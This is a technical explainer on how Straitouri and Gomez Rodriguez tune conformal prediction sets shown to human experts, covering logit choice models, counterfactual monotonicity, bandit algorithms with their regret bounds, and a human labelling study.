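# Choosing which answers to show a human expert: Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez on counterfactual prediction sets

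## Restricting an expert to a list of labels, and the first way of choosing its length

Decision support systems for classification help a person sort a case into one of several categories, as when a doctor names the condition on an X-ray or an annotator names the object in a photograph. In most of these systems, a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, suggests one label, and the person decides whether to follow it. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, work on systems that instead show a short list of candidate labels, called a prediction set, and require the person to answer from that list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), they tune the length of these lists using people's actual answers. Their method extends one from an earlier paper, which relied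 on a statistical model of how people choose. Both papers call the person who gives the final answer "the expert", whatever that person's training.

The two papers start from the problem that a classifier is more accurate on some cases than on others, so a single suggested label helps an expert only if she can tell when to follow it. If she follows it on the wrong cases, she may do worse than she would alone. Researchers have tried to help by adding confidence figures and explanations to the label. In the talk *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, Gomez Rodriguez says the evidence on these additions is mixed and seems to depend on the field of application.

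Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed a system that does not need the expert to make this judgement. In this strict design, the software removes the labels it rates as unlikely and the expert must choose from the rest. A lenient version would also accept answers from outside the list, but the expert would again have to judge when the list is wrong, and good results would depend on how well she did it. The paper compares the restriction to aircraft systems that block some of a pilot's actions in normal flight, though it says an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

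In the strict version, the expert cannot be right if the true label is missing from the list. The designer therefore needs some control over how often that happens, which the authors get from conformal prediction.

### How a conformal predictor builds the list

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's outputs into sets of labels that contain the true label at a chosen rate. The construction here is the simple one that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain for beginners in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

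For each case, the classifier gives every label a number between 0 and 1. A label's score is 1 minus that number, so a high score means a poor rating. The designer takes a calibration set of m labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier. She computes the score of the true label in each case and sorts the m scores from smallest to largest. She then picks α (alpha), the rate at which lists may miss the true label. To set the threshold, she calculates (m + 1)(1 − α), rounds it up to a whole number, and takes the score at that position in the sorted list. For a new case, the system lists every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

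In an invented example, nine calibration cases have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.26, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For a new photograph, the classifier gives 0.50 to pick-up, 0.32 to truck, 0.15 to car and 0.03 to bus. The scores of these labels are 0.50, 0.68, 0.85 and 0.97.

| α | Position in the sorted scores | Threshold | List for the new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9th | 0.90 | pick-up, truck, car |
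| 0.2 | 8th | 0.70 | pick-up, truck |
| 0.3 | 7th | 0.55 | pick-up |
| 0.4 | 6th | 0.40 | (empty) |

Each list in the table lies inside the one above it. This is always so, because a larger α can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold can remove labels but never add any. The sets are nested. (An empty list plainly lacks the true label, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest letting the expert choose from all labels in that case.)

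In the example, the threshold has to be one of the nine calibration scores, so there are only nine different predictors to choose from. An α of 0.15, for instance, gives the same lists as an α of 0.1. In general, m calibration cases give m predictors, one for each α of the form 1 − i/(m + 1), with i running from 1 to m. Once the classifier, the score and the calibration set are fixed, the only design choice left is which of these m values of α to use.

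If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 possible places among the calibration scores. The coverage, which is the chance that this score falls at or below the threshold, is therefore at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the classifier, although a bad classifier makes the lists long. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even when the classifier fits the data extremely poorly.

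Coverage is only an average over cases, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. It can be well above the target for some kinds of case and well below it for others, and it guarantees nothing about the particular list an expert sees. The list also doesn't show which of its labels is most likely, so in the strict system the expert has to judge that from her own knowledge.

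The usual guarantee assumes that the designer fixed α without looking at the calibration set, but the aim here is to tune α. Straitouri and colleagues therefore use the result that, for a given calibration set, coverage is close to 1 − α with high probability if m is large enough. By their formula, the standard deviation of the coverage is less than one percentage point for 1,500 cases and an α of 0.1. When they repeated their experiments on 100 random splits of the data, coverage was very close to the target and typically a little above it.

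The value of α still has to be chosen. With a small α, the list nearly always contains the true label, but it is long and gives the expert little help. A larger α makes the list shorter and easier to choose from, but the true label is then missing in roughly a fraction α of cases, which forces the expert into an error even where she would have been right on her own. In the simulations of Straitouri and colleagues, accuracy rose with α up to a peak and then fell. For more accurate experts, the peak came at a smaller α, and so with longer lists. This makes sense because an expert who is usually right gains little from having a wrong label removed but loses a lot if the true label is removed.

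### Predicting the expert's answers

Finding the peak requires knowing how accurate the expert would be at each α. The 2022 paper estimated this without showing anyone a list. It started from the expert's confusion matrix, whose entry C(y, y′) is the share of cases with true label y in which the expert, free to choose any label, answers y′.

The authors then needed a rule for what happens when some labels are no longer available, and they took the multinomial logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose among options. It gives each label y′ a strength u(y, y′) when the true label is y, and sets the probability of a choice proportional to e raised to that strength. The authors set each strength to the logarithm of the matching entry in the confusion matrix. The exponentials and logarithms cancel, which leaves a simple ratio, the form in which De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024),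 in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, write the model:

P(correct answer | true label y, list S) = C(y, y) / (sum of C(y, y′) over all labels y′ in S)

This holds when S contains y. Otherwise the probability is zero.

Suppose again that there are three labels, and that an expert looking at pick-ups answers "pick-up" 60% of the time, "truck" 30% and "car" 10%. With all three labels on the list, she is right 60% of the time. By the formula, removing "car" raises this to 0.6/0.9, or about 67%, and removing "truck", her more common mistake, raises it to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. If "pick-up" is removed, she is always wrong. The value of a shorter list therefore depends on which label is removed. If a higher α mostly removes "car", each such case raises her chance of success by about 7 points, while each case in which it removes "pick-up" lowers it by 60. The higher α then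 improves her accuracy overall only if it removes "car" more than nine times as often as "pick-up".

To find the best α, the algorithm uses another batch of labelled cases, the estimation set. For each of the m values of α, it builds the list for every case, applies the formula, and averages the results, counting a case as zero if its list misses the true label. It then subtracts a margin of error from each average and picks the α with the highest result. The margin is the same for every α, so it does not affect the choice.

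The margin guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the accuracy at the chosen α is at most 2√(log(m/δ)/2m) below the best available. For the values in the paper's main experiment, m = 1,500 and δ = 0.1, this is about 11 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much use for experts who are already right about 95% of the time. In practice, the chosen α performed almost as well as the best one. The margin accounts only for chance in which cases were in the estimation set, so the guarantee also depends on the logit model being correct.

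### Results with simulated experts

The main test used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 photographs in ten classes, with about 50 human labels each. Calibration used 1,500 of the images, estimation used another 1,500, and testing used the rest. The average expert alone was right with probability 0.947. DenseNet, the best of three neural network classifiers, reached 0.964 alone. The expert using the system with DenseNet reached 0.990, about 80% fewer errors than she made alone. Even with the weakest classifier, ResNet-110, which scored 0.928 alone, the expert reached 0.987.

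Letting the length vary from case to case also improved accuracy. With DenseNet, the best system that always showed the same number of labels reached an accuracy of 0.980, which is twice the error rate of the variable-length system. On artificial tasks with much weaker classifiers, an expert and a classifier that were each right half the time were right 68% of the time together. An expert with an accuracy of 0.9 stayed at 0.9 when working with a classifier at 0.3.

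These experts were simulated: "no real experts actually used our decision support system". Real people supplied the unaided labels used to build the confusion matrix, but the logit model generated the answers given with the system, and the search had used that same model to choose α. The figure of 0.990 is therefore a forecast that assumes people choose as the model predicts.

Whether they do depends mostly on an assumption that the choice literature calls the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, the relative preference between two labels never depends on what else is on the list. In the example, "pick-up" is twice as likely as "truck" whether or not "car" is on the list. Psychologists and marketing researchers have reported failures of this assumption since the 1970s.

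The case where "truck" disappears and the predicted accuracy rises from 60% to 86% gives a fairly specific reason to doubt it. Out of every 100 answers, 30 would have been "truck", and the prediction is right only if about 26 of those become "pick-up". The formula therefore assumes that people who were about to make the mistake will do as well as everyone else on their second attempt. But they may be the weaker experts, or the ones who got the blurrier photographs. If all 30 moved to "car", the shorter list would not have improved accuracy. Some people do seem to work in this order. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which participants first settled on their own label and then checked whether the list contained it. For them, the model has to predict correctly what they choose after finding their first answer missing.

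Straitouri and colleagues tested for this by moving the probability of the removed wrong labels onto the wrong labels that remained. At the extreme setting, a shorter list helps only if it contains the true label alone. The simulated expert still gained on CIFAR-10H, because accurate classifiers often produce such lists. Much of the headline result therefore comes from cases in which the expert had no choice to make. In a further check, they used separate confusion matrices for easy, medium and hard images, and the result with DenseNet was 0.987 instead of 0.990. The answers in that check also came from a logit model.

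De Toni and colleagues later compared the logit model's predictions with the answers people gave while using prediction sets in the 2023 paper's human study. The model tended to overestimate accuracy, but its predictions followed the same general trend as α changed. The trend matters more for tuning, because a model that overestimates accuracy everywhere can still put the peak at the right α. However, the model is a poor guide to how accurate people will be, and a designer who has only unaided answers cannot check where the true peak is.

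The 2022 paper proposed two further steps, estimating experts' success online, from their answers as they arrive, and testing the system with human experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez took up both in 2023 and dropped the model of choice. The difficulty is that this could require many human answers. A calibration set of m cases leaves m values of α to compare, and each value would need its own set of human answers if an answer given with one list revealed nothing about the others.

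## What one answer reveals about the lists that were not shown

An expert's answer with one list can reveal something about the others, because the software can compute which list every other α would have produced for the same photograph. The lists that the system could have shown but did not are the "counterfactual prediction sets" in the title of the 2023 paper. Once the true label is known, the designer can ask whether the same expert would have been right with each of them. Sometimes the rules of the system are enough to answer this, but in other cases the designer needs an assumption about how people choose.

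### What an answer depends on

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez set this up as a structural causal model, which specifies what each quantity in a process depends on. Its three independent inputs are the case, the expert's individual characteristics, and α. The case determines the photograph and its true label. The photograph and α determine the list, and the case, the expert's characteristics and the list determine the answer.

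In the model, the case, the expert and the list fully determine the answer. Experts still look unpredictable to the designer, who cannot see everything that sets one expert apart from another. For the model to work, an expert's "characteristics" have to include passing states, such as a lapse of attention. Because nothing is left to chance, there is a definite meaning to the counterfactual question of what the expert would have answered if the list had been different and the case and the expert had been exactly the same.

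In this model, α affects the expert's answer only through the list, so if two values of α give the same list for a photograph, the expert would give the same answer with either. This assumption is reasonable for someone who sees a few lists in an online study, but less so for a regular user. A doctor who has worked for months with a small α has learned that the list almost never omits the correct label, and she may trust a two-label list more than a colleague used to a large α would. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez avoid this complication by assuming that all answers come independently from one fixed distribution.

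### Two versions of the assumption

The assumption about people is based on studies in psychology and marketing that suggest more options make a decision harder. It has two versions, both about a pair of lists for the same photograph. The longer list includes every label on the shorter one, and both contain the true label.

Interventional monotonicity compares success rates:

P(correct | photograph, shorter list) ≥ P(correct | photograph, longer list)

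An experimenter could check this by showing the shorter list to one random group of experts and the longer list to another.

Counterfactual monotonicity compares single answers. Let R(u, v, S) be 1 if expert u, facing case v with list S, answers correctly, and 0 if not. Then for every expert u and every case v that fits the photograph:

R(u, v, shorter list) ≥ R(u, v, longer list)

An expert who is right with the longer list would therefore also have been right with the shorter one, and an expert who is wrong with the shorter list would also have been wrong with the longer one.

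The counterfactual version implies the interventional one, because averaging both sides of the second inequality over experts and cases gives the first. The reverse does not hold. Suppose that six out of ten experts recognise a cat when the list is {cat, dog, bear}, and that seven would do so with {cat, dog}. The success rate rises with the shorter list, which satisfies interventional monotonicity. But two of the original six might have switched to "dog" on the shorter list, and three of the other four to "cat". The success rates would still be six and seven out of ten, but counterfactual monotonicity would be false for the two experts who switched to "dog".

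An expert always satisfies the stronger version of the assumption if she ranks all the labels before looking at the list and then picks the highest-ranked label on it. Removing wrong labels can never turn her correct answer into a wrong one. The same holds for people who choose a label first and then check whether it is on the list, as long as they have a fixed second choice to fall back on. The assumption fails when the list changes the ranking.

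### Working through one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and there are seven values of α, numbered from smallest to largest. The classifier ranks "dog" first, then "cat", then "bear". The table shows the seven lists and what the designer can conclude from each of three possible answers. Conclusions marked "rule" follow from the strict version of the system alone, while those marked "monotonicity" need the counterfactual assumption.

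| α | List | 4th list shown, answer "cat" | 4th list shown, answer "bear" | 6th list shown, answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | cat, dog, bear, bird, elephant, chair | unknown | wrong (monotonicity) | unknown |
| 2nd | cat, dog, bear, bird, elephant | unknown | wrong (monotonicity) | unknown |
| 3rd | cat, dog, bear, bird | unknown | wrong (monotonicity) | unknown |
| 4th | cat, dog, bear | right (observed) | wrong (observed) | unknown |
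| 5th | cat, dog | right (monotonicity) | unknown | unknown |
| 6th | dog | wrong (rule) | wrong (rule) | wrong (observed) |
| 7th | dog | wrong (rule) | wrong (rule) | wrong (rule) |

If the expert sees the fourth list and correctly answers "cat", she would also have been right with the fifth, which only removes a wrong label. She would have been wrong with the sixth and seventh, because "cat" is not on them. We don't know how she would have answered with the three longer lists, since she might have chosen "bird" or "elephant" instead.

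If she answers "bear", she would also have been wrong with the three longer lists, which contain "bear" and more wrong labels. The fifth list is now the only one whose result is unknown, because it leaves out "bear" and she might have chosen "cat" or "dog" instead.

An answer of "dog" would lead to the same conclusions as "bear", because the method uses only whether the answer was right. It does not use the guess that she would probably choose "dog" again from {cat, dog}.

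When the shown list lacks the true label, as the sixth does, the designer learns nothing about the expert from her answer. She was bound to be wrong, and the designer could have marked the sixth and seventh lists as failures from the true label alone. The designer still doesn't know whether she would have answered correctly with each of the five lists that contain "cat".

Without monotonicity, either answer to the fourth list would settle three of the seven values of α: the one observed and the two whose lists lack "cat". With monotonicity, "cat" settles four and "bear" settles six. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tried "assumption-free" variants of their algorithms that rely only on the strict rule and the fact that identical lists get identical answers.

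The strict rule would not work in the lenient version of the system, where an expert shown {dog} could still answer "cat". It also fails for empty lists if the system then lets the expert choose from all labels, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest, because she may well be right. Their update rule still counts an empty list as a failure, which underrates large values of α, because they produce most of the empty lists.

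The gaps in the table also follow a pattern, so inferred results on their own make shorter lists look too good and longer lists look too bad. Suppose that counterfactual monotonicity holds for the ten experts this time, so the six who are right with {cat, dog, bear} would also be right with {cat, dog}, and that one more expert would be too. If all ten see the fourth list, {cat, dog, bear}, the designer can infer six successes and no failures for the fifth, {cat, dog}, because the four wrong answers don't show how those experts would do with it. Each inference is correct, but the inferred success rate is 100% when the true rate is 70%. For the third list, the designer can infer four failures and no successes. The paper's algorithms average inferred and observed results together, so the size of the distortion depends on which lists they go on to show.

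### Checking the assumption

No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, because an expert can answer a question for the first time only once. If she sees the photograph again with a different list, she may remember it or pay closer attention. Showing the two lists to different experts measures only success rates, which can be consistent with the assumption even when it is false, as in the example of the ten experts. An experiment could refute the assumption, though, by finding that success rates clearly rose with longer lists. Interventional monotonicity would then be false, and so would counterfactual monotonicity.

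Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore checked the interventional version, using a study in which people labelled photographs with every list the system could build. They had too few answers to estimate a success rate for each photograph and list, so they sorted the photographs into five equal groups by how often people got them right, and compared success across list lengths within each group. They counted only lists that contained the true label, and left out lists of one label, where success is certain. They also repeated the comparison separately for the more accurate and the less accurate half of the participants. People did better with shorter lists except on the easiest photographs, where they were almost always right whatever the length.

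In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call the counterfactual version "natural, albeit unverifiable". They restate the interventional version so that it must hold separately for each true label. When they repeated the check on the same data in this form, for example on photographs of bottles alone, they found the same pattern.

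This is good evidence that shorter lists help on average, but the assumption covers every photograph. A longer list could still help on some photographs in a group where shorter lists do better on average. Short lists also come more often from photographs that are easy for the classifier. People may find those photographs easier too, even within one difficulty group, so part of the advantage of short lists could come from the photographs rather than the length of the list.

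Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested how much harm a false assumption would do. For a chosen share of the photographs in the study, they took all the answers given with lists that contained the true label and shuffled which ones counted as right or wrong. An answer that was right with a list of two labels might now count as wrong. They then ran their algorithms on the altered data. When they shuffled the results for every photograph, the α found by counterfactual UCB1, one of their two algorithms, gave a success rate only 3.8% below that of the best α.

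The test is indirect because nobody can count the violations of counterfactual monotonicity, before or after the shuffling. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead use shuffling to add violations of interventional monotonicity. Since counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity, they argue that this must also add violations of the counterfactual version. Shuffling has little effect on easy photographs, where nearly all the answers were already right.

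Shuffling is also a fairly mild violation of the assumption, because it makes success unrelated to the length of the list, so longer lists are on average neither better nor worse. The result suggests that the method can cope with people for whom length makes no difference, but it is much weaker evidence about people who do systematically better with longer lists.

### When an extra option helps

Research on choice suggests that such people might exist. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy, an option that is similar to one of the others but clearly worse, leads more people to choose the option it resembles. Suppose that an expert looking at a picture of a cat is torn between "cat" and "dog" and would pick "dog". A longer list that also offers "lynx" might make her look at the ears, rule out the lynx, and settle on "cat". She would then be right with three labels and wrong with two, which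 violates counterfactual monotonicity. If this happened to enough people, the interventional version would fail as well. A decoy that resembles a wrong label is consistent with the assumption, because it makes experts less accurate with the longer list.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do not discuss decoys. The closest they come is citing research on choice overload and running two checks of their own. The overload research is only loosely relevant, since much of it concerns shoppers choosing between products, where no answer is correct and a harder decision need not be less accurate. The shuffling test does not imitate a decoy. The comparison by difficulty is the most useful of the three, because success on hard photographs fell as lists grew, which should not have happened if decoys often helped people find the true label. Marketing experiments also offer some reassurance, since the attraction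 effect appeared when numbers described the options but not when people could see or try them, and a photograph is closer to the second situation. Decoys therefore look like a minor problem for labelling everyday objects, but a doctor comparing diagnoses partly by test results may be more exposed to them.

The 2023 method replaces the logit model with a much weaker assumption about the expert, monotonicity. In the earlier pick-up example, the logit model predicted how much removing "truck" would help, whereas monotonicity requires only that removing it doesn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones. The designer can't use such a weak assumption to predict how accurate people will be at any α, and so has to show them lists and collect their answers.

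## Finding the best list length by trial, and how many answers it takes

Some of the values of α that the designer tries will produce poor lists, and experts who get those lists will answer correctly less often during the search. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives medical trials as the original application, because a trial should produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Here each "arm" is a value of α, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

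The regret of the search is the expected number of correct answers lost by not using the best α from the start. If the best α gives a success rate of 87%, and the values an algorithm uses give an average success rate of 80% over 1,000 answers, the algorithm's regret is 70.

### From 120 answers per pass to seven

Successive elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, works in passes. In each pass it tries every remaining value of α once, each time with a new photograph and possibly a new expert. It then calculates the average reward for each value and puts an interval of ±ε around it:

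ε = √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of rewards recorded for that value, and T is the total number of answers the designer plans to collect. The algorithm drops any value whose interval lies entirely below another value's interval, then starts the next pass with the rest. A calibration set of 120 cases gives 120 values of α, so the first pass takes 120 answers and adds one reward to each average.

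Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez keep the intervals and the dropping rule but infer most of the rewards in each pass. Their algorithm, counterfactual successive elimination, starts with the median of the untested values. As in the cat example, a success determines the results for all larger values, and a failure with the true label on the list determines those for all smaller ones. The algorithm then repeats this with a new photograph and the median of the values that still have no reward, until every value has one. Each answer settles about half of the remaining values, so their number falls from 120 to at most 60, 30, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, and a pass takes at most seven answers. With 1,500 values, it would take at most eleven.

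The pseudo-code in the paper needs slightly more answers than this. When the shown list lacks the true label, the algorithm records a failure for the affected values but keeps them among the untested ones, then tries the same median again. The first median is close to 0.5, and at that value about half the lists lack the true label. Even if experts always chose the true label when it was on the list, a pass would take about 8.6 answers on average. The calculations below use seven, as the paper's proof does.

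Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also adapted UCB1, another standard algorithm, which has no passes and never drops a value. At each step, UCB1 uses the α whose interval has the highest upper end. This favours values that have done well so far and values with few rewards. The counterfactual version also infers rewards for other values after each answer. It did better than counterfactual successive elimination in the tests, but nobody has proved a regret bound for it. A proof is difficult because the number of inferred rewards varies from step to step. If the expert picks a wrong label from a list at one of the smallest values of α, the algorithm may be able to infer rewards for only a handful of other values, whereas an answer at the median gives rewards for about half of them.

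### The regret bounds

The regret of ordinary successive elimination after t answers is at most a constant times √(m t log T). Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez bound the regret of the counterfactual version by a constant times √(t log m log T), if T is at least √m.

The proof follows the textbook argument for successive elimination. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the average of n independent results is far from the true rate. With the ε above, the chance that a given average is off by more than ε is at most 2/T⁴. The sum of these chances over all values of α and all points in time is still very small, and the runs in which some average is off by more than ε add at most two lost answers to the expected regret.

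In all other runs, every average is within ε of the truth. If a value remains after a check, its interval overlaps the interval of the best value, so its true success rate is at most 4ε below the best. Each pass takes at most about log₂ m answers and gives every remaining value a reward. After t answers, each remaining value therefore has at least about t/log₂ m rewards, and the loss on the next answer is at most a constant times √(log m log T / t). Summing the losses over all answers gives the bound. In the ordinary version, a pass takes up to m answers, so the bound has m in place of log m.

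The paper calls this an "exponential improvement in regret" because the new bound replaces the number of candidates, m, with its logarithm. For 120 candidates and seven answers per pass, the new bound is about a quarter as large. Both bounds depend on the number of answers, t, in the same way, so either algorithm needs roughly four times as many answers to halve its average loss per answer.

### The measured regret

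Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared six algorithms: the ordinary, assumption-free and counterfactual versions of both successive elimination and UCB1. They replayed answers from the study they had used to check monotonicity. Because that study covered every list for 1,080 photographs, each algorithm could run for 1,080 steps with a real answer at every step. They also used the full set of answers to estimate the success rate at each α, and therefore which α was best.

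Over 30 runs, the two algorithms that use monotonicity had the lowest average regret, and counterfactual UCB1 did better than the other. The standard error was always below 0.2 correct answers. One likely reason is that successive elimination starts each pass in the middle of the range, where many lists lack the true label, until it has enough evidence to drop those values. Counterfactual UCB1 can move away from them sooner.

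The ordinary algorithms were weak baselines at this scale, as the widths of their intervals show. The last row of the table adds a simple alternative that was not among the six, in which the designer picks ten values of α in advance and runs ordinary successive elimination on them.

| Algorithm | Answers per pass | Passes in 1,080 answers | ε after the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 120 values | 120 | 9 | 1.25 |
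| Counterfactual, 120 values | 7 | 154 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary, 10 values | 10 | 108 | 0.36 |

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so an interval of ±1.25 can never exclude any value. Ordinary successive elimination therefore dropped none of the 120 values in 1,080 answers and tried each one nine times. Ordinary UCB1 did not do much better, because with about nine rewards per value, the widths of the intervals matter more than the averages.

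The ten-value alternative gets almost the same precision as the counterfactual algorithm and needs no assumption about how experts choose. It may miss the best α if that lies between two of the ten, but the loss should be small if the designer chooses the ten sensibly, because neighbouring values produce nearly the same lists. She can also rule out very large values before asking any experts by measuring the share of lists that contain the true label. In the strict system, the success rate can't exceed that share. The experiment shows that inference beats a search over 120 separate candidates, but it doesn't compare inference with a search over ten.

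### What 1,080 answers can settle

With an ε of 0.30, the counterfactual algorithm drops a value of α only when its recorded average is more than 60 points below another value's. This removes the largest values, whose lists mostly lack the true label, but keeps all the plausible ones. The designer therefore still has to choose from the values that remain.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale either. Its proof limits the loss to 4ε, or 1.2 correct answers per answer, which is more than the maximum possible loss of one.

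Suppose two values of α have success rates of 87% and 82%. The algorithm can separate them only once 2ε falls below 0.05, which takes 3,200 × ln T rewards for each value. T grows with the length of the run, and at seven answers per pass the total is about 280,000 answers. Passes get shorter as the algorithm eliminates values, but even a run that started with only 15 values, and so used four answers per pass, would take about 150,000.

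Much of this comes from how cautious the intervals are, since they have to hold for every value throughout the run. A conventional test of these two values, chosen in advance, would need roughly 800 answers for each (at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). An algorithm can also have low regret without telling close candidates apart, because it loses little by using the second-best. The low measured regret is therefore consistent with the weak guarantee, but it is evidence about only one set of photographs and participants, and the theorem adds no further support at 1,080 answers.

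### Are the recorded rewards a fair sample?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fair sample of independent results. An ordinary bandit algorithm meets this condition because it records every result, good or bad, for the value it tries. In the counterfactual version, the result for one value decides which other values get an inferred reward, and the proof does not address how this affects the averages. The following example, which is not from the paper, checks that step using invented numbers and the paper's update rule.

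Three values of α give a short list A, a medium list B and a long list C. B and C always contain the true label, and A contains it 90% of the time. Experts succeed with B 82% of the time, whether or not A contains the label. When A contains the label, 30% of the experts who fail with B would succeed with A. This satisfies counterfactual monotonicity. The true success rate with A is 0.9 × (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.3), or 0.787, so B is the better choice.

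The algorithm starts each pass with B, the median. Out of 1,000 passes:

- In 820, the expert succeeds with B. The algorithm infers 738 successes for A and 82 failures, where A lacks the label.
- In 180, she fails with B. In 18 of these A lacks the label, and the algorithm infers a failure. In the other 162 it can't tell what would have happened with A, so it shows A for a new photograph and records about 127 successes.

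This gives A 865 successes in 1,000 passes, a rate of 0.865 instead of 0.787. The error comes from the 162 passes. The experts in them had just failed with B, and only 30% of them, about 49, would have succeeded with A. The algorithm replaces these hard cases with ordinary ones, in which people do much better. (If values stay on the untested list after an inferred failure, as in the pseudo-code, the recorded rate is 0.863.)

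The algorithm makes the opposite error with longer lists. If the true rate with C is 0.80, the algorithm infers 180 failures for C from the failures with B. It tries C on new photographs in the other 820 passes and records 656 successes.

| List | True success rate | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 0.787 | 0.865 |
| B (medium) | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| C (long) | 0.800 | 0.656 |

The worst of the three lists now looks like the best. More answers don't help, because they only narrow the intervals around the wrong numbers. Once the algorithm has dropped C, it starts each pass with A. Starting with A gives A a fair average of 0.787 but lowers the recorded rate for B to about 0.72. In a long enough run, the algorithm drops B as well and then loses about 3.3 correct answers per hundred. Its regret grows in proportion to t, which contradicts the √t rate in the theorem.

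Valid inferences can still limit the possible values of a success rate. In the example, the successes inferred from answers with B imply a rate with A of at least 0.738, and the share of lists that contain the label limits it to at most 0.90. The true rate is 0.787, but finding it requires answers given with A.

Research on pricing also suggests that the theorem is too strong. In Slivkins's pricing example of partial feedback, a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, and one who refuses would also have refused any higher price. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, studied a seller whose customers each hold one of K private valuations. They proved that, with T customers and T at least K³, every pricing strategy has regret of at least order √(KT) in some cases, even if the seller knows the K valuations.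 Inferring how customers would have responded to other prices is therefore not enough to replace K with log K in the regret bound.

Choosing a list length has the same structure as setting a price. A higher price brings in more per sale but fewer sales, and a longer list contains the true label more often but makes it harder to pick out. Expected revenue is the price times the chance of a sale, and expected accuracy is the chance that the list contains the true label times the chance that the expert would then pick it out. The lower bound should therefore carry over to any algorithm that sets α without looking at the photograph. If it does, a bound that depends only on log m could not hold for all large m. For m = 120, however, the result of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues applies only from about 1.7 million answers, so it does not rule out large savings in short runs.

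Neither problem undermines the measured regret, because Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez calculated it from success rates in the full set of answers rather than from the algorithms' own averages. Over 1,080 steps, the intervals are also too wide for an error of a few points to eliminate a good value. The distortion matters more to a designer who runs the algorithm for a long time or uses its averages to estimate accuracy. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez have released their code and data, so other researchers could measure the distortion by comparing the recorded averages with the success rates in the full data.

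### What the designer has to supply

Both counterfactual algorithms need the true label after each answer, because without it they can't score the answer or infer anything from it. This is easy with photographs that someone has already labelled. In a clinic, the true diagnosis may arrive weeks later or never, and the algorithm would have to keep choosing lists without the latest results.

A designer can avoid the delay by tuning α on old, labelled cases and fixing it before the system is used. Regret then matters less than the chance of ending up with the best α, because wrong answers during tuning harm nobody. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez leave guarantees about that chance to future work, though they note that the standard versions of both algorithms have them.

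The assumption of one fixed distribution also matters once the system is in use. The averages pool answers from different people, so the chosen α suits the average expert in the group. If a hospital buys a new scanner or hires less experienced staff, the old averages may lead the designer to the wrong α. Successive elimination is especially vulnerable to such changes because it never reconsiders a value it has dropped, so the designer would have to restart the search.

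## Testing the system with people, and what average accuracy leaves out

The algorithms replayed answers from 2,751 people, whom Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each of the 1,200 photographs showed one of 16 kinds of thing, such as a bear, an oven or a bicycle, under visual noise. The photographs came from an existing dataset with four levels of noise, and the researchers used a level at which people sometimes give the wrong answer. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier, a neural network called VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time.

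Covering every possible list took 19,200 pairs of photograph and list, and the participants gave 194,407 answers, about ten per pair. The study cost £7,150, a little under 4 pence per answer. A designer who only wants to tune α doesn't need such a complete record. One tuning run uses 1,080 answers, which would cost about £40 at this rate. Hiring doctors would cost far more, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez name expense as an obstacle to repeating the study with specialists.

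### Why the lenient version did worse

In the lenient version, an option called "Other" let participants name a label outside the list, although the instructions encouraged them to choose from it. The strict version had the higher success rate at every competitive value of α. At very large values, the two success rates converged because many lists were empty, and both versions let people choose from all 16 labels when that happened.

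The study also compared ways of choosing α. The value found by counterfactual UCB1 gave a clearly higher success rate than the value chosen by the 2022 method with its logit model. The values that counterfactual successive elimination had not dropped also gave a clearly higher success rate, on average, than the 2022 method's value. The study shows these results as curves and doesn't print a success rate for the best α. De Toni and colleagues print one, 0.919, for the same classifier and noise level, but they used answers generated by a logit model.

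The strict version has an advantage even though the lenient one lets people choose a label outside the list when the list is wrong. To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted answers in the lenient version and found that wrong answers given when the list contained the true label consistently outnumbered correct answers given when it didn't.

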